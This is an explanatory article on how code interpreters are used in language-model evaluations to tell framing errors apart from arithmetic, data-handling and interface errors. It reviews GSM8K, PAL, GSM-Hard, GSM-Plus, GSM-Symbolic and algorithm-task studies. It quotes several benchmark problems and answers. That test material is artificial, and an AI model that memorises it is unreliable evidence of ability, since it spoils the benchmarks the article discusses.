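# Using code interpreters in language-model evaluations to separate reasoning failures from arithmetic and data-handling limits

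## Why evaluators give models a code interpreter, and what the inference assumes

A code interpreter runs program code written by a language model, usually Python in an isolated environment, and returns the output to the model. Evaluators use it to help diagnose why a model gets a quantitative question wrong. The model may have misunderstood what to work out, or it may have understood but made an arithmetic mistake. If it can use code for the arithmetic, those mistakes should disappear, and the remaining wrong answers should show where its understanding fails.

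Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They gave models 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science and had every model answer with a Python function, which a computer then ran. They concluded that the remaining bottleneck for the leading models "lies less in raw calculation than in domain-specific judgement". The distinction matters in practice because attaching a calculator can fix arithmetic slips but doesn't help a model that chooses the wrong calculation.

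### How a language model calculates

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of characters, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and appends it. This process has no separate step for arithmetic, so the model writes the digits of a sum the same way, from left to right.

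Language models write numbers from left to right, but carries in addition move from right to left. The sum of 444,444 and 555,555 is 999,999, but adding one to the first number makes it 1,000,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last column. A model that writes the answer directly has to get the carries right before it has written the columns they come from. Many models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words before the answer, and can work through the columns there, though each step is another chance to make a mistake.

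*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that four models with no special training in arithmetic were 98.5 to 100% accurate on simple additions. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested longer sums, asking models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of random numbers of every length from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without a tool, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. In most of the failures, the model had either misaligned the two numbers or carried wrongly in a column where the digits add up to 9 or 10. Together, these two mistakes accounted for 92.4% of the errors of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5.

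The shifting seems related to tokens. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits from the left, with any one or two spare digits at the end, and its accuracy was higher when the length was a multiple of three. The carrying errors looked more like independent slips. If a model slips with probability *p* at each borderline column, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A typical 75-digit sum has about fifteen of them, so a slip rate of only 2% would reduce the chance of a correct answer to 74%. Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day found that when small Qwen models get one of the last digits wrong, the wrong digit usually still has the correct parity.

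A table usually reaches the model as a long string of text. To total a column, the model has to find the right cell in every row, remember which rows qualify and keep a running sum. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen et al., 2026) gave ten model configurations private-equity spreadsheets as text. Average accuracy was 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which listed 152 companies in 8 funds. The files also differed in layout, but other tests found that performance fell as the amount of data grew. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), one model's accuracy at counting and totalling across documents fell from 92.6% to 59.6% as the material grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) found that every type of model got worse at numerical aggregation beyond 500 items.

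Code removes much of this difficulty. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) found that, across 15 models, writing code often beat answering directly when the task was to filter or aggregate data. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), programs written by one Qwen model gave the right answer on all 1,200 aggregation tasks when executed.

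### What happens in a call, and why an offer is not use

A language model only writes text, so the harness has to run any code. The harness is the software around the model in a test, which supplies prompts and tools, limits time and turns, and checks answers. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop. The model reasons in words and writes a block of Python where it judges code useful. The harness extracts the block, runs it and appends the output or error message to the text. The model then continues and may write more code. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or has made eight calls, and each program has 60 seconds to finish. In one example, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the model's first program ran out of time. The model then wrote a faster search, followed by a program to check the moves the search had found.

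The interpreter will multiply correctly, but the model can still get the other steps wrong. It has to recognize that the problem calls for multiplication, write code that matches its plan, and copy the result into its answer.

The model also has to call the interpreter. Results "with code" often establish only tool access, meaning that the harness offered the interpreter, and not tool use, meaning that the model called it on the task in question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists simple arithmetic among the things that Claude answers directly even when it could run code. Gemini also decides when to call the tool, according to Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API*. Ran and colleagues removed the choice by accepting only answers that their computer had produced by running the model's code. This ensures tool use, but it also requires every model to write a working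 program. Two models specialised in climate science scored between 0.8 and 3.1% under this rule and did better when they could answer in prose.

### Framing, computation and interface failures

Suppose a question includes a school's table of exam scores for five pupils. Three sat the exam and scored 60, 70 and 80. The other two were absent, and the table shows a 0 for each. The question asks for the average score of the pupils who sat the exam, which is 70.

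Suppose a model averages all five rows and answers 42. The arithmetic is correct, since 210 divided by 5 is 42, but the model has averaged over the wrong group. Framing means turning a question into a definite problem by choosing the quantity, data, method and assumptions to use. A framing failure is a wrong answer that would stay wrong even if a computer did every calculation correctly.

If the model instead picks the right three rows, adds them up to 220 and answers 73.3, this is a computation failure, meaning that the set-up is correct but the model slipped in arithmetic, in following steps or in handling data. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, make much the same distinction when they audit written reasoning step by step. They separate a model that misunderstands where it is in a problem, and so chooses a wrong step, from one that chooses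 a sound step but then miscalculates or looks up the wrong item.

An interface failure occurs when a model breaks the rules for calling the tool or formatting the output. The model might write correct code for the three rows but put it inside the wrong markers, so the harness never runs it, or answer "seventy" where the checker accepts only digits. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, required models to solve school algebra problems in Python between fixed markers. They separately counted answers that broke the output rules, programs that crashed or ran too long, and programs that ran but produced a wrong number. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures broke the output rules, and a test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have counted them as mathematical errors.

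### The inference and its five assumptions

Evaluators assume that a code interpreter eliminates computation failures, so they conclude that any remaining failures are failures of framing. They often add a no-tools condition, in which the same model does the same tasks without the interpreter, and treat the difference between the two scores as the share of errors due to computation. The method comes from program-aided prompting, in which a model writes a program instead of a worked solution.

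Evaluators offer the tool on every task, not just those that plainly involve arithmetic, partly to keep conditions uniform. If only some tasks came with a tool and a prompt describing it, that might explain a difference in scores between two kinds of task. Evaluators also don't have to decide beforehand which tasks are computational, which is part of what they want to find out. Chen and colleagues note that it is often hard to predict whether code or text will work better. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026), a test of finding patterns hidden in data tables, supplies Python for all questions because models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell.

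*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a task's label is a poor guide to whether code will help. Eleven models attempted 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner, with and without code execution and with everything else the same. With code, success rose by 10.6 percentage points on tasks that involve filtering by several conditions, as one would expect, but also by 7.6 points on tasks that require exact judgements about thresholds and limits. An evaluator who had withheld the tool from the second group would have attributed the lost points to poor judgement. The figures do not isolate arithmetic, because the labels overlap and code also let the models bundle many calls to the simulated product into one program.

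For the inference to hold, five things have to be true:

1. The model uses the tool, and the tool works.
2. The tool covers all the computation that the task needs.
3. Calling the tool adds no errors.
4. The tool opens no route around the reasoning that the evaluator wants to test.
5. Nothing except framing is left over to go wrong.

Models given a code interpreter do not always use it. Bie and colleagues included a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which did far better than the other models on long sums, usually by writing a short script. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not call the tool or miscopied the output. These were not framing failures, since the task was simply to add two numbers. Not calling the tool is often sensible, though. Zheng and colleagues found that the tasks on which models never ran code were relatively easy, and that scores on them hardly changed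 when the tool was available. Comparing tasks with and without tool use is therefore misleading, because models use code on the harder ones.

Code interpreters have technical limits. Google's stops after 30 seconds and cannot read or write files, and Anthropic's has no internet access and only the libraries already installed. A model can also turn a sound plan into a faulty program. The interpreter runs that program as written, so the computation failure remains. *ISA-Bench* (2026), which has models write code for different processor instruction sets, therefore scores the plan and the implementation separately.

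Reasoning failures are harder to separate from data-handling limits in SleuthBench. With Python, six models answered 83.8% of questions about data quality correctly but only 41.9% of those about how one variable affects another. When Jia and colleagues added ready-made statistics and fitted effects, accuracy on the second kind rose to 68.0%. The models could therefore understand many of the questions they had failed with Python alone. But the ready-made statistics also left the models fewer choices of method to make, and choosing a method is part of framing the problem. The boundary between the two depends on what the tool supplies, so it would be rash to attribute the whole 26-point gain to either.

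*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) switched off code execution after early runs in which models resorted to brute-force computation, ran into time-outs and errors, and generally did worse than without it. Researchers have also measured separately how much the rules for calling the tool reduce performance.

A code interpreter can also let a model answer by brute force, without the reasoning the question was meant to test. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers below 10,000 contain no repeated digit, and the evaluator wants to see whether the model can count by cases. The model can instead write a few lines of code that check every number, and get the right answer without counting by cases. The evaluator would then misread this success as evidence that the model could already do the reasoning and lacked only the arithmetic.

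Failures that remain when a model has a code interpreter can also have causes other than framing. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) examined 200 runs by agents that had code tools and worked on material such as audio and video. Trouble with finding or knowing facts was the largest class of error for three of the four agents, at 35 to 43%, and some runs failed because the agent misheard the audio. An ambiguous question will also produce wrong answers from models that chose a reading its writer did not intend. The answer key can also be wrong. Ran and colleagues re-examined an older atmospheric benchmark and flagged 19 of its 67 question templates for defective keys; removing those templates raised accuracy in code by 6 to 18 points.

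Ran and colleagues have better evidence for their conclusion than just the failures that remain when models can run code. They changed one condition in a problem so that the usual method no longer applied, and worked out in advance what number that method would give. Several models returned exactly that number. Such a match directly identifies a framing failure, because an arithmetic slip would be unlikely to produce the predicted number.

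### An invented example with 100 tasks

The figures below are invented. One model attempts 100 tasks twice, once without an interpreter and once with access to it.

| | Right with interpreter | Wrong with interpreter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without interpreter | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong without interpreter | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The table pairs each task's results with and without the tool. With the tool, the model solved 35 tasks it had failed without it, but failed 5 it had previously solved. If the report gave only the averages, 40% without the tool and 70% with it, a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the tool had rescued 30 tasks and left 30 framing failures.

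Nobody could recover this from the averages. If the model solved *c* tasks only without the tool, the two averages imply that it solved 30 + *c* only with it, 40 − *c* both times and 30 − *c* neither time, but *c* can be anything from 0 to 30. If *c* were 30, the model would have solved all 30 residual tasks without the interpreter, and there would be no reason to suspect its framing on any of them.

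In the table, *c* is 5. The model solved those five tasks without the interpreter, so unless it was lucky, it could frame them, and the calling rules or a bad program are more likely causes of its failures with the interpreter. The evaluator has to read the transcripts of the other 25 failures one by one. Suppose they show 6 tasks on which the model never called the tool and made an arithmetic error, 4 that needed a fact it did not know, and 3 with a faulty answer key. That leaves 12 framing failures, whereas the averages suggested 30.

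Tasks can also move between cells by chance. Zheng and colleagues ran every task three times, and without code execution their strongest model, Kimi-K3, solved 87.6% of tasks at least once but 58.8% all three times. Nearly three tasks in ten had different outcomes across identical attempts. With one attempt per condition, some of the 35 rescued tasks and some of the 5 lost ones would probably have changed outcome even with the same tools, so an evaluator needs repeated runs before drawing strong conclusions from a single cell.

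Whether 40 or 70 is the fairer score depends on what the evaluator says the test measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. If the test is meant to measure unaided calculation, 70 is too generous. If it is meant to measure how well models set problems up, 40 is too harsh because arithmetic slips lower it, and 70 is closer only to the extent that the five assumptions hold. The answer format can also change what a test measures. Ran and colleagues gave models the same atmospheric problems in two forms, one with four answer options and one that required computing a number in code. After corrections for guessing and near misses, accuracy was 20 to 39 points higher with the options, and still 12 to 27 points higher after they removed the faulty keys. Some models worked out a wrong value, wrote that it was not on the list, and got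 the mark by picking the nearest option.

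## Grade-school word problems: where the method came from

The method grew out of work on school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that OpenAI paid people to write. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Because the mathematics is easy, most of the difficulty lies in reading the question correctly and ordering the steps. OpenAI's GPT-3 models still failed many of the problems, and arithmetic mistakes were a common cause.

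### A calculator inside the answer

Cobbe and colleagues handled the arithmetic by adding notes to the training solutions. Each note repeated a calculation from the solution in double angle brackets, such as <<4*2=8>>. Models trained on these solutions learned to write similar notes. During testing, once a model had written a calculation and an equals sign, the software computed the result in Python and inserted it in place of the model's own digits. If Python could not evaluate the expression, the model continued unaided.

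The calculator was meant to raise scores, but it also made some errors easier to interpret, because it did not affect which calculations the model set up. One problem asks how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German shepherds, which eat 5 kg a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kg a day each. The largest model, after fine-tuning, multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added the results and answered 56 kg instead of 147 kg. Its arithmetic was correct, but it counted only one dog of each breed.

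In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how common each kind of failure was. They showed models eight problems with solutions written out in words, and the models imitated those solutions on new problems. They then read 50 wrong answers by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and sorted them by the smallest change that would have made the reasoning correct.

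| Change needed | Answers | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the arithmetic | 4 | 3 × 25 × 8 given as 300 |
| Replace a number in an equation | 8 | Weekly hours multiplied by an hourly wage of 30 instead of by 50 weeks |
| Add one missing step | 11 | Recipes with 20 and 40 instructions never added together |
| Rewrite much of the reasoning | 27 | 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver, taken to mean 80 silver coins |

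A calculator alone would have corrected only 4 of the 50 answers, or 8%. Another 17 contained both arithmetic errors and some other fault, so fixing the arithmetic would not have been enough to make them correct. In the wage example, the model's plan was sound, but it put the wrong number into the equation. A calculator would also have returned 450 for 15 × 30, so it would not have fixed this computation failure.

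Wei and colleagues then ran the models' written equations through Python and carried each corrected result into the later equations. LaMDA's score on GSM8K rose from 14.3% to 17.8%. If 8% of all its wrong answers had needed only a calculator, the score should have risen by about 7 points. The mismatch doesn't mean much, because the 8% comes from only 4 answers out of 50, and the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Stronger models gained even less. Google's PaLM rose from 56.9% to 58.6%, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, rose from 63.1% to 65.4%.

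The same calculator raised LaMDA's score by 11.4 points on MAWPS, a collection of mostly simpler problems. When a problem is easy to set up, arithmetic accounts for more of the remaining failures. The share of errors due to computation therefore depends on both the model and the test, so an evaluator can't assume that a share measured on one test holds for another.

### Writing the whole solution as a program

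In late 2022, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) independently replaced the worked solution with a program. In both methods, the model writes code for the entire problem and a Python interpreter runs it. Chen and colleagues aimed to separate computation from reasoning. They pointed out that a model's errors accumulate over a long run of additions, whereas a program can repeat an addition fifty times in a few lines.

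Gao and colleagues give the example of a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. How many loaves does it have? Working in words, a model added 93 and 39 to get 132, subtracted 132 and then 6 from 200, and answered 62. A correct program could look like this:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
print(baked - sold + returned)
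```

The program prints 74, which is correct. The answer in words is wrong because the model subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them. Its arithmetic was correct, since 200 − 132 − 6 is 62, and a program with the same mistake would also have printed 62. So if writing a program helps with this problem, it must be because the model sets the problem up differently in code.

The scores suggest that this happened often. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in Chen and colleagues' experiments. FinQA is a set of questions about company accounts.

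| Test and model | In words | In words, with calculator | As a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Codex | 63.1 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 92.0 | – | 97.2 |
| FinQA, Codex | 40.4 | – | 64.5 |
| FinQA, GPT-4 | 58.2 | – | 74.0 |

The gains are largest on questions about financial accounts, where figures often run into the millions and models that reason in words make more calculation errors. On GSM8K, however, the calculator added only 2.3 points to Codex's score, while writing a program added 8.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the calculator, which they consider too rigid to correct many of the calculations in a solution written in words. Another possibility is that code helps a model organise the problem.

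Gao and colleagues found that both the interpreter and the way the program was written affected the score. In one test, Codex wrote the program and then had to state the result itself, without an interpreter. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K, far below the 72.0% it solved with the interpreter and little better than the 19.7% it solved when it answered immediately without any working. In another test, they replaced descriptive variable names such as `money_left` in the example programs with single letters, and the score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for reasoning in words. Variable names make no difference to an interpreter, so the descriptive names must have helped the model write the right program.

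Switching from words to code therefore changes two things at once, which makes the difference in scores a less reliable measure of computation failures. Some of the 8.5 points probably came from better framing.

Writing programs can also make a model less accurate. An early GPT-3 model that was poor at coding, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems when it reasoned in words but only 8.6% when it wrote programs. Some problems also need more reasoning after the program has run. In one problem about two trains, the program calculated that they would meet after 2.05 hours, but the question asked for a time of day, so Chen and colleagues had to pass the result back to the model to finish in words.

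### GSM-Hard: the same problems with larger numbers

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the test requires little difficult arithmetic. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, which leaves the solution steps unchanged. When Codex worked through the problems in words, it scored 65.6% on GSM8K and 23.1% on GSM-Hard. When it wrote programs for an interpreter to run, its score fell less, from 72.0% to 61.2%.

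The large numbers might have made the arithmetic harder or confused the model into reasoning differently. To find out, Gao and colleagues compared 25 of Codex's solutions in words with its solutions to the original versions of the same problems. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of the 25 pairs, and they concluded that arithmetic was the main cause of the drop. This check is useful for any test of this kind because it examines how the model set up the problem instead of inferring that from the score.

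But their published examples suggest that the check was fairly loose. In a problem about contact lenses at 10% off, the model ignored the discount with the original price and applied it with the seven-digit price, yet the pair is marked as identical. In a problem about baskets of food, the model applied the discount correctly in the original and incorrectly in the version with the large number. That pair is marked as different, and the change in reasoning would have produced a wrong answer even with perfect arithmetic.

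The programs' score also fell by almost 11 points. An interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so the score should have stayed about the same if the new numbers had affected only the arithmetic. Either the large numbers led the model to write worse programs or something was wrong with the new questions.

Some of GSM-Hard's questions and answers may be unreliable. Gao and colleagues could not recalculate 1,319 answers by hand, so for most problems they took a program Codex had written that gave the right answer to the original, and ran it again with the new number. A program that had reached the original answer by luck would have put a wrong answer in the key, although they checked 25 programs and found no such case. Random numbers can also make a sensible question nonsensical. One problem asks how many yellow cars are in a rink that holds 75 cars in total. GSM-Hard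 changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738, so the arithmetic gives −46,593,607 yellow cars. A checker that expects a number would mark a model wrong for correctly objecting to the question.

### GSM-Plus: irrelevant facts

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) changed the structure of problems as well as their numbers. It contains eight variants of each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, 10,552 in total. GPT-4 drafted the variants, and people corrected nearly a fifth of them. Three of the eight changes affect only the numbers, by using different digits, more digits, or fractions and decimals in place of whole numbers. The other five add a step, reverse the question, reword it, insert an irrelevant fact, or remove a fact that the solution needs.

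Li and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy fell from the original problems to the variants, as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) quotes their results for two types of change. When the numbers changed, accuracy fell by 11.8% for models that wrote programs and 14.0% for models that reasoned in words. When irrelevant facts were added, it fell by 40.6% to 43.9% for models that wrote programs and 31.8% to 39.4% for models that reasoned in words.

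An irrelevant fact can cause a reasoning error that a code interpreter won't catch. Suppose Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the other nine for $2 each, which earns her $18. A variant adds that she feeds two eggs to her parrot and a neighbour gives her two to replace them, so her earnings don't change. A model might write a program that subtracts every egg Janet uses, including the parrot's, but leaves out the neighbour's eggs. The program would then print 14, even though its arithmetic is correct.

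The programs and the worded solutions came from different models with different training, which weakens the comparison. CodeLlama-7B, which wrote programs, and LLaMA-2-13B, which used words, solved nearly the same share of the original problems (25.3% and 25.4%). Over all eight changes, CodeLlama-7B lost 40.6% of its accuracy and LLaMA-2-13B lost 34.8%. That fits the same pattern, but CodeLlama-7B is also the smaller model. Requiring a program may also make it harder for a model to respond that a question can't be solved, which is the correct response when a necessary fact is missing.

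Li and colleagues concluded that models that only write programs also need guidance in natural language. For an evaluator, this means that offering a code interpreter can increase framing failures while it reduces computation failures. Later experiments used GSM8K with distracting text to measure how much the tool-calling rules themselves hurt performance.

### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over its results

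The best-known claim about reasoning to come out of these problems is based on GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues presented in 2025. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new questions than on the originals. A model that can reason through a problem should do equally well whether it is about Anna's 12 apples or Omar's 17, so they concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than genuinely reasoning.

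Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all of them open-weight, and questioned that conclusion. Their first objection is statistical. Fifty variants of one question aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the template hard will tend to fail many of them. They therefore fitted the following equation for each model, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer:

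log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*

*V* is 1 for a new variant and 0 for an original question, and *u* is a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each template. The number of interest, *b*, is negative if variants are harder than originals from the same template. Refitting the equation 2,000 times, each time with a new random sample of the 100 templates, showed how far *b* depended on the choice of templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, without any correction for testing 20 models at once.

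This doesn't prove that the other 12 were unaffected. Each model answered only 100 original questions, so the test could easily miss a drop of a few points. A drop across many models is also some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, all the models' scores would drop together.

The second objection is that the variants were slightly harder. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new questions tend to be larger than in the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, confirmed the difference. To test whether larger numbers led to more failures, Długosz and colleagues scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so that every extra digit adds about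 1. The bakery problem, with 200, 93, 39 and 6, scores about 6.6, and would score 7.6 with 2,000 loaves instead of 200. When they added this score to the equation, the difference between variants and originals was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

They also gave the eight models four new prompts. Two asked for solutions in words, in a new format, and two asked for a Python function that an interpreter would run. With either code prompt, larger numbers no longer predicted more failures, as one would expect if larger numbers had mainly been causing arithmetic errors.

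The case for an arithmetic failure is strongest for phi-2, a small Microsoft model. It did significantly worse on the variants with both new prompts in words, but not with either code prompt. For five other models, the difference disappeared with all four new prompts, including the two in words. An evaluator who tried only the code prompts would have credited the interpreter with fixing these models' arithmetic, when a change of wording was enough. This kind of control takes little work, and neither of the 2022 papers on programs had one that kept the answer in words but changed its format to match.

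Some of the eight models showed other kinds of failure. Gemma-2b did worse on variants with one of the new prompts in words, but not with the one that made it list the given quantities before solving. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. Meta-Llama-3-8B is one of the five models for which all four new prompts removed the difference, but it often returned nothing when it had to use an unfamiliar format in words, which looks like an interface failure. These explanations are tentative because they rest on whether an effect was significant under each prompt separately, and a small change in an effect can move it across that threshold. One result, for Phi-3.5-mini with a code prompt, had a *p*-value of 0.0495.

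The re-evaluation weakens the claim that changing names and numbers exposes a general inability to reason. However, it tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It also left out the GSM-Symbolic questions with irrelevant clauses, where Mirzadeh and colleagues had found the largest drops in accuracy, so it does not show how much irrelevant information harms these models.

### Reading transcripts and labelling the errors

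An evaluator can also skip the interpreter and label each wrong answer by its error, as Wei and colleagues did with LaMDA's 50 failures. The evaluator then tests the model in only one condition, with no tool-calling rules to cause extra errors, and sees the faulty step itself. But many wrong answers have more than one fault, and someone has to decide which one counts.

Wei and colleagues counted an answer as an arithmetic failure only if nothing else was wrong with it, which gave a figure of 8%. Counting every answer with an arithmetic error would have given 42%. Both figures are valid, but the lower one estimates how many answers a calculator would correct, and the higher one estimates how often the model miscalculates.

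Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, shows how much can depend on this choice. The study tested three Polish language models on tasks in a simulated weather service, such as looking up two temperatures and averaging them. Each model ran at six levels of compression, which stores the model's parameters less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Software labelled the failures by going through a list of rules and stopping at the first that applied:

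1. If the final answer was wrong, the failure was arithmetic, unless it was only a matter of rounding.
2. If the output was badly formed, the model had broken the protocol.
3. If the final answer was missing, or the tool calls were unexpected or out of order, the failure was one of tool use.

The software labelled 130 of the 140 failures by one of the models, PLLuM, as arithmetic. But only 39 of the 140 matched a single rule, and in 90 cases PLLuM had both given a wrong answer and used tools incorrectly. If the software had applied the rules in reverse order, 101 failures would have received a different label, and most of PLLuM's failures would have appeared to be problems with tool use. Prejzner noticed this and based the conclusions about PLLuM on counts of every fault, not on the single labels.

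These labels came from automatic rules, and a careful human reader might often have identified which fault came first. A model that looks up the wrong city and then averages the temperatures correctly has not made an arithmetic error, even if the first rule labels it as one. But people also need a rule for answers with several independent faults, and they don't always apply it consistently, as the contact-lens example in GSM-Hard suggests.

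Mistakes in the scoring can also make labels wrong. In an early run of Prejzner's test, 14 of 96 apparent arithmetic failures occurred because a model had rounded an intermediate result and the checker accepted only the unrounded answer. Some models later computed the right temperature but returned it as a number when the checker required text.

A tool test doesn't require the evaluator to choose between faults, since the answer with the tool is either right or wrong. It also works well with labeling, because an evaluator can label the failures, predict which ones a calculator will fix, and then supply the calculator to check the predictions. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, did something close to this with Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They sorted a small model's errors into miscalculations and planning failures. Miscalculations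 were frequent with both three and four numbers, while planning failures were much more common with four. They then trained a version that could call a calculator, and the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt rose from 26.4% to 35.8%.

In teaching the model to use the calculator, Xu and Wang also repaired its training examples, replacing faulty reasoning with reasoning that reached the right answer. The new version therefore had better examples as well as a calculator, so those 9.4 points may not be the proportion of puzzles that the model had failed only through miscalculation. To measure the effect of the calculator alone, Xu and Wang would have had to train a third version on the repaired examples without it.

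### Where these benchmarks stand now

GSM8K is now too easy for leading models. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 had already solved 97.2% of it with programs, and small, cheap models now do as well without programs. Kutakh gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 1,000 pairs of original and modified questions from GSM-Symbolic. The model answered them in three ways: in words, with a single program, and with code written and run one step at a time.

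| Method | Originals correct (%) | Variants correct (%) | Right on original, wrong on variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 |
| One program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 |

Programs no longer have the advantage they had in 2022, and if anything they did slightly worse. Kutakh's explanation is that a current model rarely gets arithmetic at this level wrong, so the interpreter has little to correct, but the model can still set a problem up badly in code. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.096), and the calculation treated the three sets of results as independent although they came from the same questions.

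A single template accounts for much of the gap between 18 and 31. In it, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The programs failed 9 of its 11 variants, and reasoning in words failed 2. But the quoted phrase is ambiguous. It could mean 40 fewer than the 60 cannoli he has just bought, for a total of 200 items, or 40 fewer than the 100 he now owns, for a total of 240. A model that answers 240 hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

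Flaws like this matter more when a model fails so few problems. When Cobbe and colleagues had people solve a sample of GSM8K again, 1.7% of the problems still produced disagreements, which they took as an estimate of how many were broken or ambiguous. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 2.1% of the original problems when it worked in words. The two figures come from different samples, but they are close enough that an evaluator can't assume a strong model's remaining errors are failures of reasoning. GSM8K and its variants can still separate arithmetic errors from errors in setting up the problem in small or heavily compressed models, which make enough of both to compare. For stronger models, evaluators have had to find tasks with longer calculations or less obvious set-ups.

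## Algorithm tasks: writing code, simulating it and running it

Algorithm tasks ask for the result of a well-defined procedure, such as sorting a list, finding the shortest route through a network or filling in a table of intermediate values. They involve longer calculations than school word problems, and an evaluator can make the procedure much longer without making the question harder to understand.

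Models usually do far better on these tasks when they can write and run code. But switching from reasoning in words to running code changes both the form of the reasoning and whether the model or a computer carries it out. Gao and colleagues had briefly tried to separate the two effects by making Codex work out the results of its own programs. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds a full experiment around the same idea.

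### Three routes to an answer

Take an invented question: what is the largest total you can make from the list 4, 1, 1, 9, 3 without using two neighbouring numbers? The answer is 13, from 4 and 9. Tong and colleagues had models answer algorithmic questions by three routes:

- Words only: the prompt forbids code, and the model explains its reasoning and gives an answer.
- Simulated code: the model writes a Python program, works through it in text and gives the answer it expects the program to return.
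- Executed code: a computer runs that same program, and the output is the answer.

For the invented question, the program could be:

```
def solution():
    take, skip = 0, 0
    for x in [4, 1, 1, 9, 3]:
        take, skip = skip + x, max(take, skip)
    return max(take, skip)
```

Here `take` is the best total that uses the current number, and `skip` is the best total that leaves it out. To simulate the program, the model has to update both values for each number in the list, giving (4, 0), (1, 4), (5, 4), (13, 5) and finally (8, 13). A mistake in any of these updates can make the answer wrong, and running the program in Python avoids such mistakes.

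The model carries out the steps itself whether it reasons in words or simulates code, so comparing the two shows the effect of writing a program. The effect of execution can then be measured by running the same program in an interpreter and comparing the results with the model's simulation.

The 40 tasks came from CLRS-30 (thirty algorithms from a standard computer science textbook), the NP-Hard-Eval benchmark, and a set that Tong and colleagues made. Six models attempted all 1,113 problem instances with three random seeds, which gave 20,034 attempts by each route. The models were Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Gemini Flash 2.5, so the main experiment included no frontier model. The programs could use five scientific libraries as well as ordinary Python.

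### Running the code produced almost all of the gain

| Route | Correct (%) | Gain over the row above (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 17.21 | – | – |
| Simulated code | 17.37 | 0.15 | −0.30 to 0.61 |
| Executed code | 48.84 | 31.47 | 29.20 to 33.71 |

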